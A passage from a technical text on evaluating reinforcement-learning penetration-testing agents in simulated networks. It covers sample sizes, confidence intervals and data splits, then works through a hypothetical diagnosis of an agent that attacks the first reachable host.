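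Another way to rule out difficulty as the cause of a lower score is to make the task easier. Blüml and colleagues changed Atari games so that people would do at least as well as before, for example by stopping all the cars in a road-crossing game. They checked this with 128 people, each of whom practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variant for 15 minutes each. Every type of trained agent they tested did worse on the variants overall. For an attack agent, one could add a direct connection to the subnet that holds the goal and change nothing else. The old path would still work and there would be a shorter one, so difficulty would be unlikely to explain a much lower win rate.

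### How many networks and training runs to use

If a researcher tests an agent on $K$ networks with $M$ episodes on each, the standard error of the average win rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{KM}}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the spread of the agent's true win rates between networks and $\sigma_w$ the spread due to chance within a network. More episodes shrink only the second term.

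Suppose an agent always wins on 90% of networks and never on the rest. If a researcher runs 500 episodes on one network, the measured win rate will be either 100% or 0%, and neither is close to the truth. If the 500 episodes are spread evenly over ten networks, the win rate has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. With one episode on each of 500 networks, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Ondřej and colleagues ran their 500 episodes on a single network, which used a sixth set of addresses.

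If an agent solves $\hat p$ of $n$ randomly drawn networks, a standard 95% interval for its success on the whole distribution (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 45 of 50 networks, this gives about 79 to 96%. For 40 of 50, it gives 67 to 89%, so sets of this size can't reliably distinguish the two success rates. Comparing each network with its own changed copy is more sensitive. If five networks switch from a win to a loss and none switches the other way, the probability of that happening by chance is $(1/2)^5$, about 3%.

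The interval also covers only one trained agent. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Simon and colleagues used five runs for each setting in NASimJax.

Researchers need three separate sets of networks, one for training, one for tuning and one for the final test. Tuning includes choosing settings and picking the best saved version of an agent. Machado and colleagues note that the best score seen during training is a biased estimate, so the chosen version needs a second, independent evaluation. The bias can be large. If 20 saved versions all have a true success rate of 80%, each is tested on 50 networks, and chance affects each version independently, the best one will solve 45 on average, an apparent success rate of 90%. The bias is smaller when all the versions face the same networks, because they tend to succeed and fail on the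 same ones.

Generating the sets with different random seeds can keep them apart, but one should still check for duplicates, such as the twin networks in Becker and colleagues' reordering experiment. Once a result on the final set leads to a change in the agent, that set has become a tuning set.

### From results to causes

The table pairs common patterns of results with their most likely causes. The patterns can overlap, because one agent may have several shortcuts.

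| Pattern of results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| About as bad as the random agent, even on training networks | Failure to learn, or observations that merge different situations |
| Drops after renaming but not after reordering | Looks up hosts by name or address |
| Drops after reordering; an extra host at the head of the list hurts whether or not it is reachable | Has learned separate rules for separate list positions |
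| Drops after reordering; attacks the decoy only when it is reachable and first | Attacks the first reachable host |
| Wins no more often than a blind replay, although exploits sometimes fail | Follows a fixed action sequence |
| Wins from the usual start but not after a detour on the same network | Policy confounding |
| Drops only when hosts are added | Untrained list positions, or too few steps |
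| Still breaks into hosts competently after the goal moves, but goes to the old place | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Catches up when the step limit rises | A rule that transfers but is slow |
| The reference agent does just as badly | A harder network or a poor training method |

A hypothetical agent reads hosts by position and remembers what it has found. It trained on 200 generated networks of 12 hosts and has 30 steps per episode. It wins on 46 of 50 new networks from the same generator, so by the usual test it has hardly overfitted, but it wins on only 19 of 50 networks from a second generator.

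On 50 of its training networks, the frozen agent wins 47 times and a random agent wins three times, so the frozen agent has learned something. The following results are for copies of those 50 networks, each with a single change. The reference agents were trained on networks with the same kind of change.

| Change | Agent's wins out of 50 | Reference agent's wins out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| New names | 47 | – |
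| New order | 21 | 44 |
| New connections | 41 | 42 |
| Two more hosts at the end of the list | 44 | 45 |
| New software | 43 | 45 |
| New goal location | 44 | 46 |

Only the new order seriously hurts the agent's performance. The agent wins six fewer times with the new connections, but the reference agent does not do meaningfully better on those networks, so they are probably just harder.

A win usually takes six exploits, each of which fails 10% of the time. Blind replays of 50 recorded wins succeed 27 times, compared with 47 for the agent, so the agent is reacting to failures. Scrambling the services cuts its wins to 11, which means it uses them, presumably to choose exploits. Scrambling the connections leaves it with 46 wins, so it evidently picks its targets without considering what they connect to.

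The agent attacks the first reachable host and works its way down the list until something succeeds. It attacks a reachable decoy before any other host on 46 of the 50 networks when the decoy is at the head of the list, but on only two when the decoy is at the end. With an unreachable host at the head instead, the agent still wins 45 times, so the shift in positions is not the problem. Raising the step limit on the reordered copies from 30 to 120 increases its wins from 21 to 46.

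The problem probably comes from the first generator, which lists the most useful host in each subnet first. New networks from that generator follow the same order, so the usual test did not reveal the problem. To confirm the diagnosis, the researcher sorts the second generator's hosts the same way, and the agent's wins there rise from 19 to 38. A reference agent trained on the second generator wins 42 times. With 50 networks, the remaining difference of four could easily be chance.

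The researcher can test the diagnosis further by training a new agent of the same design with the host list shuffled in every episode. If the diagnosis is right, the new agent should win about as often on reordered copies as on the originals, and it should no longer prefer the decoy when the decoy comes first. If the preference persists, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. The new agent's final test needs a fresh set of networks, because the researcher has already used results from the second generator's 50 networks to make decisions.
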